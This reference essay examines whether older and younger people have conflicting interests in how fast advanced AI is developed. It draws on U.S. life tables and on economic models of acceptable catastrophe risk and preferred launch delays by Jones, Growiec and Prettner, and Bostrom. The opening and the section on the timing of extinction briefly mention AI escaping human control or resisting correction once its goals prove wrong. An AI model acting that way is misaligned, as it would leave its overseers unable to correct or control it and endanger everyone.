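# Age and the Pace of AI: Do Older and Younger People Have Opposed Interests?

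## The claim that old and young want AI at different speeds

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, including medical research. Such systems could shorten the search for new treatments from decades to years. They could also escape human control and kill a great many people, a danger that some of the researchers working on them take seriously. Governments and companies have some choice about how fast to develop AI. Going slower would leave more time for safety work but delay the treatments.

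Older people generally have less time left to live than younger people, so the choice of how fast to develop AI affects them differently. Some writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), conclude that old people have reason to want advanced AI sooner than young people do.

The catastrophe risk is the probability that advanced AI kills everyone, or nearly everyone, now alive. The medical benefit weighed against it could be anything from better cancer drugs to rejuvenation, meaning medicine that returns old people to the health and death rates of young adults.

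### The claim at its strongest

Suppose developers could either launch advanced AI today at some risk of catastrophe, or spend ten years on safety work and then launch it at a lower risk. A woman of 80 would probably die before the safer launch. Her grandson of 20 would almost certainly live to see it. He would get the medicine AI makes possible at 30, when he would still hardly need it, and at less risk. If an early launch went wrong, he would lose nearly all of his adulthood, while she would lose only the last part of a long life.

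An older and a younger person can agree on every fact, including how dangerous AI is and how good the medicine will be, and still do best under different timetables. The claim deserves attention because more research and better public information would not remove this conflict, as they might if it came from one side's ignorance.

The claim depends on four conditions. Delay has to lower the risk of catastrophe; if safety work achieves nothing in those ten years, the grandson gains nothing by waiting. The medicine has to follow the launch quickly enough to reach the grandmother, and it has to work on someone who is already 80. Ordinary research must also not be about to deliver the same treatments, since she could then have them without running the risk.

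### What a life table shows

Official life tables quantify the difference between the two. The most recent U.S. tables are in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), from the National Center for Health Statistics. They show how many of 100,000 hypothetical newborns would still be alive at each age if they faced 2024 death rates throughout their lives.

The two relevant columns are the yearly chance of death and remaining life expectancy. The yearly chance of death, which formal models call the mortality hazard, is the probability that a person of a given age dies within a year from ordinary causes. Remaining life expectancy is the average number of years that people of a given age have left at current death rates. For example, 58,997 of the original 100,000 people survive to 80 and live another 552,320 years in total, which is an average of 9.4 years each. People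 who reach 80 still have years left on average, even though life expectancy at birth was 79.0 years in 2024, because the average at birth includes everyone who died young.

| Age | Yearly chance of death | Remaining life expectancy | Chance of dying within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 59.7 years | 0.9% |
| 50 | 0.39% | 32.0 years | 5.5% |
| 80 | 4.62% | 9.4 years | 56% |

The last column follows from the survivor counts. Of the 58,997 people alive at 80, only 25,811 reach 90.

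An 80-year-old is about 65 times as likely as a 20-year-old to die in a given year, while the 20-year-old has only about six times as many years left. The claim therefore rests more on the risk of dying while waiting for AI than on what a catastrophe would take away. Even the sixfold figure may exaggerate the difference in what they would lose, because it assumes that lifespans stay as they are now. If rejuvenation is a real prospect, a failed launch would also deprive the 80-year-old of that chance, so she would lose far more than 9.4 years.

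Arias and colleagues explain that their figures are limited because they come from a period life table, a snapshot of one year's death rates. A cohort life table would follow real people, such as everyone born in 1970, from birth until the last of them died, so it can't be completed while any of them are alive. Today's 20-year-olds will turn 80 in the 2080s and face the death rates of that decade, not those of 2024. If medicine keeps improving at all, 59.7 years is too low. The error is smaller for older people, who have fewer years left for progress to affect.

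Age is also a rougher guide to time left than the table suggests. American Indian and Alaska Native men have 49.3 years left on average at age 20, and Asian American women have 48.5 at age 40. The two groups are nearly equal on the measure the claim relies on, though one is twice as old as the other.

### Delay and never

How far old and young people diverge depends on how long AI is delayed. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), defends speed by arguing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", a reversal of the title of a well-known book against building superintelligence. This is an argument against giving up advanced AI permanently, and it applies equally to a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old.

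A delay with an end date is different, because the harm depends on how long it lasts. A ten-year delay would do a 20-year-old very little harm. At current death rates, about 5 per cent of today's 20-year-olds would die during a thirty-year delay, compared with 37 per cent of today's 50-year-olds and practically everyone who is now 80. Over seventy years, about three in four of the 20-year-olds would die too. The boundary between "young" and "old" in this argument therefore shifts with the length of the delay. Fifty-year-olds belong with the young for a pause of two or three years, and with the old for a moratorium of thirty.

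wolajacy also argues that a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on a long slump in AI research. If that is right, a vote for a short delay is in practice a vote for a long one, and many middle-aged people who thought they could afford to wait could not. If work resumes on schedule, they can.

### People now alive and people not yet born

The argument so far has counted only the effects on people who already exist, leaving out those who might be born later. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. (Some versions also count people who will be born whatever happens.) The main rival is the total view. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) describes it as the view that creating a person who lives fifty happy years is just as good as adding fifty happy years to the life of someone already here.

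How much delay is justified depends greatly on which of these views one holds. Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Utilitas* that galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. If all the people who might ever live count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who counts only existing people has to weigh deaths from old age during the wait against deaths in a catastrophe, and that trade-off comes out differently for the grandmother and the grandson.

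People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have argued at length about whether the case for delaying AI depends on people not yet born. The usual argument for delay is that extinction would destroy a vast future, so even a small reduction in its probability outweighs the losses from starting later, and that delay brings such a reduction by giving safety researchers more time. Critics accept this reasoning for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, but doubt that it applies to AI, because AI systems that displaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. If those systems had experiences or preferences that mattered morally, the far future would not be empty. The critics suspect that the usual argument expresses an attachment to the human species. Without that attachment, they say, what remains is the interest of people now alive,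 many of whom would die of ordinary diseases during a delay.

Some defenders of delay reply that the next human generation will share far more of living people's values than an AI civilisation would, so losing that generation would be a loss by living people's own standards. Another reply is that someone in their mid-twenties who thinks AI is more likely to kill them in the next twenty years than illness and accidents combined can want a slower pace for purely selfish reasons, while admitting that they would think differently with five years to live. Critics answer that ordinary death is less rare at that age than people suppose (in the 2024 table for men, 4.4 per cent of 25-year-olds die before 45) and that most people in their twenties have older relatives they love.

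The selfish reply is sound but limited, and others have reached similar conclusions without counting future generations. Lewis noted that extinction in 2018 would have meant 7.6 billion premature deaths, a vast harm even without counting the people who would have been born later. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Ethics of existential risk* cites the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 work as a defence of the view that future people do not matter morally, and adds that a catastrophe could still be among the worst things imaginable on that view. The case for delay therefore does not depend on counting future people, but without them a 25-year-old can make it more easily than an 85-year-old.

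For the same reason, young people are poor stand-ins for future generations. Someone born in 2150 loses nothing if advanced AI arrives in 2100 instead of 2030, as long as it arrives safely, but today's 20-year-old would probably be dead by then. With a delay that long, young and old people alive today share an interest that conflicts with the interests of their descendants.

### Interests, wishes and claims

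People discussing age and the pace of AI often conflate three questions: what pace is in each age group's interest, what pace each group says it wants, and whose interests should count for more when they conflict.

Which AI launch date is in an 80-year-old's interest depends on their prospects, even if they have never heard of AI. Anyone can work out the best date from a life table, a catastrophe risk and an assumption about the medicine AI might bring. The answer is only as good as these assumptions, which are very uncertain.

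Surveys and elections show what people say they want, which can differ from their interests for good reasons. The grandmother may prefer to wait because she cares more about her grandson's next sixty years than about her own next nine, and he may want to hurry for her sake. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people want things that a count of their own healthy years leaves out, such as happy children and a world that does not end.

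Beliefs about AI's danger can also matter more than age. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who gives his age as 58, calls the case for faster AI "abhorrent" because he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. At American death rates, a 58-year-old has about a 6.5 per cent chance of dying before 65. A 58-year-old who thinks an AI catastrophe is more likely than that over the same seven years has more to fear from AI than from all ordinary causes of death combined, and so can want delay for selfish reasons.

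When old and young people answer a survey differently, their age may not be the reason. If older people phone friends instead of texting because small screens tire their eyes, that is an age effect, a difference due to how old people are, and today's texters will call more as their own sight fades. If older people call because they grew up before text messages existed, that is a cohort effect, due to when people were born, and the habit will disappear with them. If everybody called more during the lockdowns of 2020, that was a period effect, due to what was happening to everyone at the time. A single survey cannot separate age from cohort effects, since everyone who is 80 in a given year was born at about the same time. Researchers need surveys from many years, and even then they need further assumptions, because a person's age is always the current year minus the year of birth.

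The conflict of interest mixes age and cohort in an unusual way. A policy that favours the old, such as a generous pension, can eventually benefit the young people who pay for it, provided they live long enough. Advanced AI, however, would arrive only once. A person's year of birth determines how old they are when it arrives, and people disadvantaged by the timing would not get another chance.

Whose interests should count for more is an ethical question that cannot be settled with life tables or surveys. Someone who agrees that the grandmother stands to gain more from faster AI development may still put the grandson first, for instance on the fair innings view that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan, which she has already had. Others who accept the same figures may put her first because she has less time left.

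## Models of how much catastrophe risk each age should accept

Suppose developers can launch advanced AI now or never, and cannot wait until it is safer. Each person's acceptable risk is then the highest risk of catastrophe at which they are still better off with AI than without it. Estimates range from well under 1 per cent to 97 per cent. Much of the spread arises because some models count only the money AI could bring, while others count extra years of life.

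### Gambling for income

The Stanford economist Charles Jones first weighed the risk of AI against its economic benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he imagined a society deciding how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption per person by 10 per cent and adds a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, a risk figure Jones made up to illustrate the trade-off. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk come at once, after society has chosen the number of years. If people survive, they enjoy the higher consumption permanently.

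To compare money with the risk of death, Jones valued a year of life at $250,000, a typical American figure that economists derive from what people pay to reduce small risks of dying. That is about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000, so a 1 per cent chance of losing a year of life is as bad as losing about 6 per cent of a year's consumption. AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, so the first year of running it is worth the risk. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, it would be equivalent to losing about 12 per cent of consumption, and society should never switch the AI on.

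Age makes no difference to this calculation. The higher income would last for the rest of a person's life, and a catastrophe would take away the rest of that life, so having fewer years left shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

The bet gets worse as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they would give up more of it for another year of life. On Jones's figures, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, written γ (gamma), which here measures how fast extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total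 extinction risk of 4 per cent.

This large difference arises because well-being has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. Economists score the well-being from each level of consumption as its utility, and Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. With γ at 2, the formula is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level and the 7 is derived from the price of a year of life. Life today scores 6. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, multiplying it by ten raises it to 6.9, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Someone with a score of 6 who can gain at most 1 more point should therefore refuse any gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of death.

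Jones also worked out a launch-or-never version in which consumption grows by 2 per cent a year without AI, so people would get some of the gains even if AI were never launched. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the acceptable risk would be only 7.1 per cent with γ at 2, and 2.6 per cent with γ at 3. With γ at 1, people should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for infinite riches, which Jones finds unappealing. Houlden (2024) added ordinary growth to the switch-on model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a forum post on Jones's paper. This cut the best running time from 37 years to 15 in one case, and to zero in another.

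Jones gives everybody the same 1 per cent yearly chance of death, so age matters only if a reader changes that number. With death rates that match Americans' remaining life expectancy at each age and γ at 2, the acceptable risk even for infinite riches rises only from about 8 per cent at 20 to 10 per cent at 50 and 12 per cent at 80 (this reference's own calculation from Jones's formula). Older people accept slightly more risk because they would not live to see much of the ordinary growth.

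### Other growth rates and other catastrophes

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) tested how far such results depend on the assumptions ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). It compared ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year with AI-driven growth of 5 to 40 per cent, and varied γ from 0.7 to 2 and the discount rate from 0.2 to 5 per cent. The discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. In the baseline case, with γ at 1.5, a 3 per cent discount rate and 30 per cent growth, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28 per cent. Lowering γ to 1 raises it to 45 per cent. Growth matters much less, since with γ at 1.5, raising growth to 40 per cent increases the acceptable risk only to 0.30 per cent.

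The figure of 0.28 per cent is far below the 7.1 per cent that Jones found for infinite riches, even though Jones assumed more risk aversion there. The main reason is that the two models value life differently. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero where consumption only just keeps a person alive. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount, which makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption when γ is 1.5. In Jones's model, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Using Jones's value in Growiec and Prettner's baseline case raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 to about 16 per cent (again this reference's own calculation). The very low figure is therefore weak evidence that people should refuse nearly all risk, because these models depend heavily on an assumption that few readers would notice.

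Growiec and Prettner also varied the timing of extinction in their model. An AI might be safe at first and become dangerous later, for instance because it resists correction when its goals turn out to be wrong. In the baseline case, a planner acting for society would accept certain extinction if it came no sooner than 196 years after AI takes over the main decisions. If the yearly risk kept rising along with consumption, the planner would never accept AI.

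Their paper does not discuss age, but a yearly chance of death works much like a discount rate, since both make later years count for less. The 3 per cent rate roughly fits a 50-year-old with no other reason to discount, and the 5 per cent rate fits a 65-year-old. With γ at 1 and 30 per cent growth, the younger person would accept certain extinction if it were at least 42 years away, and the older person if it were at least 30 years away. Older people lose less from a late catastrophe. But if extinction would come immediately or not at all, the younger person would accept a 45 per cent risk and the older person only 34 per cent, because an economic boom takes decades to build and the younger person would enjoy more of it.

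Income therefore gives the old slightly more reason than the young to want AI if incomes jump all at once, but less if they rise gradually. Growiec and Prettner's calculations don't include longer individual lives, which are the grandmother's main reason for wanting AI soon.

### What longer life changes

Jones did include longer life. If AI that raises growth to 10 per cent also halves the yearly chance of death, from 1 to 0.5 per cent, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 to 29.0 per cent with γ at 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent with γ at 3. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones sums up the effect as a jump from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more.

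The ceiling that makes extra money nearly worthless does not apply to extra years of life. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so people can trade one directly for the other. The 25 per cent figure follows from a short calculation. Someone with a constant 1 per cent yearly chance of death has an average of 100 years left. Jones also discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, which reduces the value of those years to 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 50. Halving the chance of death raises that to 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.01), or about 67. Risking 50 for a chance at 67 breaks even when the chance of losing everything is 25 per cent. The extra income accounts for the few points above 25 in Jones's results.

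Jones's model assumes a constant chance of death, which no real population has. Halving that chance adds a hundred years of life in the model but only a few for real people, whose death rates stay low for decades and then rise rapidly. The jump to 25 per cent comes from doubling life expectancy, a much larger medical achievement than "halving mortality" suggests.

Jones's society also includes people not yet born. If AI makes people infinitely rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ at 2, because the loss from extinction counts for more. If AI also halves death rates, giving the future more weight instead raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower death rates make the population grow faster for ever. Nobody alive today gains from those additional people, so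 this part of the result has no bearing on whether the interests of today's old and young conflict.

### The accept-or-refuse rule, age by age

Bostrom offers a simpler rule, which leaves out income and counts only people who already exist. Launching AI raises a person's life expectancy if the chance of surviving the launch, multiplied by life expectancy with AI, exceeds life expectancy without it. Rearranged, this gives:

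acceptable risk = 1 − (life expectancy without AI ÷ life expectancy with AI)

For the world as a whole, Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. If rejuvenation kept everyone's annual chance of death at a healthy 20-year-old's level, about 0.07 per cent, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If AI raised the average only to 60 years, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

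Like Jones, Bostrom calculates these limits only for an average person. The table below gives limits for three ages, calculated for this reference by applying the rule to the 2024 U.S. life table from Arias and colleagues.

| Age | Years left without AI | Acceptable risk if AI halves death rates | Acceptable risk if AI adds ten years | Acceptable risk if AI brings rejuvenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
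| 20 | 59.7 | 11% | 14% | 96% |
| 50 | 32.0 | 17% | 24% | 98% |
| 80 | 9.4 | 30% | 52% | 99% |

If death rates are halved at every age, a person's chance of reaching any later age becomes the square root of what it was, so a 64 per cent chance becomes 80 per cent. For the column on halved death rates, adding up these new chances gives a 20-year-old about 67.2 more years on average, a 50-year-old 38.5 and an 80-year-old 13.3. The 20-year-old gains the most, 7.5 years against the 80-year-old's 3.9, but still has the lowest acceptable risk, because under the rule that risk depends on the gain relative to the years at stake.

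Older and younger people disagree most when the medical gains are modest. If AI adds ten years of life, a 20-year-old should refuse it and an 80-year-old should accept it when the catastrophe risk is between 14 and 52 per cent. If AI brings rejuvenation, they disagree only when the risk is between 96 and 99 per cent. Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews. At 20 per cent, everyone in the table should accept AI that brings rejuvenation. If it adds ten years, the 20-year-old should refuse and the other two should accept. If it halves death rates, only the 80-year-old should accept.

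An average hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose AI would add ten years to everyone's life at an 18 per cent risk of killing them all. The remaining life expectancy of Bostrom's average person would rise from 40 years to 41. An 80-year-old's would rise from 9.4 years to 15.9, but a 20-year-old's would fall from 59.7 to 57.2. A government that considered only the average would launch the AI, even though this would reduce the life expectancy of its youngest adults.

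### Impatience, caution and better health

The near-agreement between ages about rejuvenation depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Many people value distant years less, and Bostrom tries discount rates of up to 5 per cent in later models. At his middle rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 years of life are worth only about as much as 33 undiscounted years. A 20-year-old's ordinary remaining life is already worth about 27 years on the same scale, so rejuvenation adds little, while an 80-year-old's is worth about 8. By this reference's own calculation, the acceptable risk of a launch that brings rejuvenation becomes roughly 17 per cent at age 20, 39 per cent at 50 and 76 per cent at 80.

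That disagreement is wider than any in the table. Great medical gains would therefore unite the generations only if people care about the far future of their own lives almost as much as about the next few years. If people are more impatient, rejuvenation would divide old and young more than a modest gain would, because the 80-year-old would benefit at once, while the 20-year-old already expects decades of good health.

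The rule also ignores people's aversion to risk. It rates a coin flip between doubling one's remaining life and dying at once as exactly as good as not betting, but Bostrom points out that few people would take the bet. He suggests a correction from health economics in which each additional year is worth somewhat less than the one before. With his middle value, doubling a person's remaining life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. Older people still accept more risk than younger people under this correction, but the acceptable risk for ten extra years falls from 14 to 11 per cent at 20, from 24 to 18 per cent at 50, and from 52 to 42 per cent at 80.

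Bostrom's fuller formula allows for better years as well as more of them. If AI made every remaining year twice as good without adding any, the acceptable risk would be 50 per cent at every age, because everyone would be risking their remaining life for a chance to double its value. Better health would therefore make the acceptable risk differ by age only if it improved life more at some ages than at others. For example, restoring an 80-year-old's hearing, memory and knees would raise the acceptable risk for the old above the figures in the table.

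### Would the rule approve killing 97 per cent of humanity?

One objection to the rule starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the catastrophe risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is then the same gamble as the certain death of a random 97 per cent of people, because each person has a 3 per cent chance of survival either way. But almost everyone would call it monstrous to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The critic adds that the all-or-nothing gamble is even worse in one respect, because 3 per cent of humanity could rebuild and have descendants, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do so.

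Jones acknowledges the same weakness in his own model, which treats the death of 10 per cent of the population the same as a 10 per cent chance of extinction. He writes that the common instinct to treat them differently could lower the limits on acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument for that instinct. A family or species can recover from independent deaths by having more children, but not from an event that kills everyone at once.

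The best reply is that the rule only shows whether a launch would raise a person's life expectancy. Lengthening people's expected lives does not make it right to impose a gamble on them, just as a favourable survival rate does not entitle a surgeon to operate without consent. Killing people selected by lottery also differs from allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, even at the same odds, because the lottery sacrifices some people for the benefit of others, while in the all-or-nothing gamble everyone shares the same fate.

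Given this reply, the rule holds up as a measure of self-interest, which is how the table uses it, but not as a guide to policy. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to set the limit lower, and the rule doesn't determine how much lower. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He compares launching AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The comparison is fair for an 80-year-old considering only her own prospects. But a patient who consents to surgery risks only her own life, and an AI launch would also risk the lives of 20-year-olds who should refuse under the same rule.

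## Models of how long each age should want to wait

The accept-or-refuse rule allows only two choices, launching now or never, but developers could also launch later, after more safety work. A person's preferred delay is how long they would wait before launching advanced AI, counting only their own prospects. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but some people will die of ordinary causes before the launch. Old and young people who nearly agree about whether to launch can have preferred delays that differ by decades.

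### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom models the choice of when to launch by assuming, as in his accept-or-refuse rule, that people have 40 years left on average without AI and 1,400 after a successful launch. He gets the 40 years by giving everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of death in every year before the launch. The catastrophe risk starts at some level and falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances. A person's expected years are the years lived while waiting, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The best delay maximises this total.

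If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.1 months. At a starting risk of 5 per cent, people should launch at once, and at 50 per cent they should wait 9.4 years. Very fast and very slow safety work both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 90 per cent a year, waiting 1.3 years removes most of it. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, waiting reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

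### A rule for one person

When the medical gain is very large, the years before the launch hardly matter in the model, and a person should choose the delay that gives the best chance of being alive after a safe launch. That chance is the probability of surviving the wait multiplied by the probability that the launch goes well.

If a launch today has a 20 per cent risk of going badly, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18 per cent. The chance of a safe launch rises from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional rise of 2.5 per cent (82 ÷ 80 = 1.025). A person who waits that year also runs their ordinary risk of dying, so they should keep waiting as long as the yearly proportional rise in the chance of a safe launch exceeds their own yearly chance of death. Bostrom cites a 2021 forum post by Binder that reached a similar rule, which compares the rate of safety improvement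 with the background risk.

The next table applies this to three ages, using death rates from the 2024 life table of Arias and colleagues. The table and the other figures by age below are this reference's own calculations.

| Age | Chance of reaching a safe launch today | If the launch is a year away | If it is ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 81.9% | 92% |
| 50 | 80% | 81.7% | 88% |
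| 80 | 80% | 78.2% | 41% |

The 80-year-old should not wait at all, because her 4.6 per cent chance of dying this year is larger than the 2.5 per cent rise. The other two should wait, but only for a limited time, because each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. That reduction gets smaller every year, while their death rates climb as they age.

The 50-year-old should want to wait about nine years, until the gain in safety from another year only matches the chance of dying during it. The risk from launching is then 7.7 per cent, and another year would raise the chance of a safe launch by 0.8 per cent, about the same as a 59-year-old's yearly chance of death. The 20-year-old should want to wait 21 or 22 years, when the risk is about 2 per cent and the yearly safety gain and chance of death are both close to 0.2 per cent. The preferred delay reaches zero for people in their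 early to mid seventies.

These dates are approximate, because a 50-year-old who waits eight or ten years instead of nine has almost the same chance of reaching a safe launch, about 88 per cent. The calculation also uses a period life table, which assumes that death rates stay constant, so ordinary medical progress would lengthen the delays, most of all for the young.

The same rule gives the level of risk at which each person would stop waiting and launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, that level is about 0.7 per cent for a 20-year-old, 4 per cent for a 50-year-old and 32 per cent for an 80-year-old. Under the accept-or-refuse rule, all three would accept risks of 96 per cent or more in exchange for rejuvenation. Given the prospect of enormous medical gains, old and young agree that AI is worth a gamble but disagree on when to take it, because the young lose little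 by waiting for better odds.

### What a constant death rate hides

Bostrom's average person would wait eight months in a case where a real 50-year-old would wait nine years, because the model assumes a constant 2.5 per cent chance of death each year. In the United States, that is the death rate of someone in their early to mid seventies. A real person who can expect to live another 40 years, the average in Bostrom's model, is about 41 and has roughly a 3 per cent chance of dying within ten years, compared with 22 per cent in the model.

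The model has so many early deaths because a constant death rate also lets a few people live far beyond 100, and the early deaths bring the average back down to 40 years. With real death rates, a 41-year-old's preferred delay is about 13 years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, in a world of about 8.2 billion people, gives a yearly chance of death of 0.76 per cent. Using that rate in his formula also lengthens the delay, from eight months to about 11 years.

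Much of the urgency in the published figures therefore comes from a simplification made for mathematical convenience. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says the models mainly illustrate patterns of reasoning. Even without that simplification, a higher chance of dying soon shortens the preferred delay.

A single constant death rate also rules out any conflict between ages. If 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds have the same chance of dying every year, they have the same life expectancy and the same preferred delay. Giving each age its own constant rate, chosen to match its remaining life expectancy, only partly solves the problem. Bostrom's formula would then have a 20-year-old wait four years and a 50-year-old not wait at all, because a constant rate still counts some deaths that will happen in old age as deaths in the next few years.

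Economists call this assumption "perpetual youth". *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses it to study how the prospect of death makes people impatient. Each year, a person in the model may die individually or with everyone else in an extinction. If each risk is 1 per cent a year, the person has a 55 per cent chance of surviving thirty years, and so values a benefit that far away at 55 per cent of the same benefit today. Someone who cares only about themselves has no reason to treat the two risks differently.

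For people who care about their descendants, births make up for individual deaths, because children can enjoy what their parents did not live to see. In a population of constant size, births make up for deaths completely, and extinction is the only remaining source of impatience. The paradox in the title of Growiec and Prettner's paper is that people who come to believe extinction is likely will value the future less, and so will be less willing to pay to prevent extinction. They allow one exception, for people who trust that a particular measure, such as pausing dangerous AI work, will lower the risk. Those people can support the measure and become more patient at the same time.

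The paper does not compare ages, but its reasoning bears on the conflict in two ways. A grandmother who values her family line as much as her own life has no selfish deadline, and could be as patient as her grandson. (She would then no longer be taking a person-affecting view.)

The other implication is that the risk of a disaster during the wait, such as a nuclear war, gives the young a reason to hurry that is unrelated to ageing. Such a risk adds the same amount to everyone's yearly chance of death, which is a large proportional increase only for the young. An extra 0.5 per cent a year would cut the 20-year-old's preferred delay from 21 or 22 years to about 12, and the 50-year-old's from nine to about seven.

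However, the risk of death explains only a small part of the impatience that researchers measure. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of 33 per cent a year. That is several times the chance that even an 80-year-old will die within a year.

### Faster and slower safety work

The 20 per cent starting risk and the yearly fall of a tenth are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values. The next table varies both, and its last column shows Bostrom's published results for his average person.

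| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 | Bostrom's average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 21–22 years | 9 years | None | 8 months |
| 20% | 1% | 20 years | None | None | None |
| 20% | 50% | 7 years | 5 years | 1½ years | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 10% | 13 years | 2 years | None | None |
| 50% | 10% | 27 years | 15 years | 3 years | 9.4 years |

Faster safety work narrows the difference in how long each age should want to wait. If the risk halves every year, even the 80-year-old should wait a year and a half, and the gap between her ideal wait and the 20-year-old's shrinks from more than two decades to about five and a half years. If progress is slow, only the 20-year-old should want to wait. He gains little by waiting, since the risk would still be 16 per cent after 20 years, but he loses even less.

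The higher the risk of launching today, the longer people of every age should want to wait. An 80-year-old who thinks a launch today would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone should wait three years, longer than a 50-year-old who puts the risk at 5 per cent. A large enough disagreement about the risk can therefore outweigh the effect of age.

### Smaller gains, impatience and better lives

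Rejuvenation is the most generous assumption about what AI could do for health. If AI only added ten years to each person's remaining life, everyone should wait longer, including the 80-year-old. She would be risking her remaining nine years to gain ten more, so she should wait about two years for a safer launch.

Discounting also lengthens the delay in Bostrom's model. It shrinks the value of the centuries after a successful launch, but barely reduces the value of the next few years, which a failed launch would take away. At a 3 per cent discount rate, his average person should wait 2.6 years instead of eight months.

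The better life would be after the launch, the less time people should want to wait. If it is also twice as good as life now, Bostrom's average person should launch at once, even with the 3 per cent discount rate. Adding his correction for risk aversion raises the delay to 1.1 years. Making life after the launch a thousand times better instead of ten times better changes little, because a person still has to be alive to enjoy it and the launch still has to go well.

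The effects at different ages are as follows, with a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year.

| What a safe launch brings | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large gain in lifespan | 21–22 years | 9 years | None |
| Ten extra years of life | 31 years | 17 years | 2 years |
| Rejuvenation, with 3% discounting | 26 years | 11 years | None |
| Rejuvenation and life twice as good, with 3% discounting | 5 years | 3 years | None |

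The last row changes the results most, cutting the gap between young and old to five years. An impatient 20-year-old who expects AI to double his quality of life loses something every year he goes without it, whether or not he is in danger of dying. Older people have the same reason to hurry. Claims that the young should want a long delay therefore assume that AI's main benefit is a longer life. If the main benefit is a better life, and people are impatient for it, the young should want AI almost as soon as the old do.

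### A short pause once AI is ready

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then test it and use it to help with their research. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easiest problems. In one of his schedules, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. If the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years, the point at which the rate drops from 25 to 5 per cent.

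Under the simple rule, the same schedule gives a pause of about four months at age 80, four years at 50 and 14 years at 20. The grandmother, who wanted no delay when progress was steady, now has a selfish reason to support one. Every age group benefits from the first few months of a pause at this stage, and those months add more safety to the launch than any later months would.

Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old and young people have different reasons to like each part of this advice. In one of his examples, AI will be ready in five years, and safety work until then reduces the risk by only 5 per cent a year. If the starting risk is 20 per cent, his average person would skip those five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. An 80-year-old would also gain from skipping them,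 but a 20-year-old would not, because even slow safety work improves his chances by more than his small yearly risk of death reduces them.

The length of a pause also determines who could carry it out. A company with a lead over its competitors could use that lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, about as long as the 80-year-old would want to wait. The longer pauses that would suit younger people would need governments to impose them or countries to agree on them, and Bostrom thinks these are more likely to go wrong. Work could move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Computing power could also build up during the pause and make progress more abrupt afterwards.

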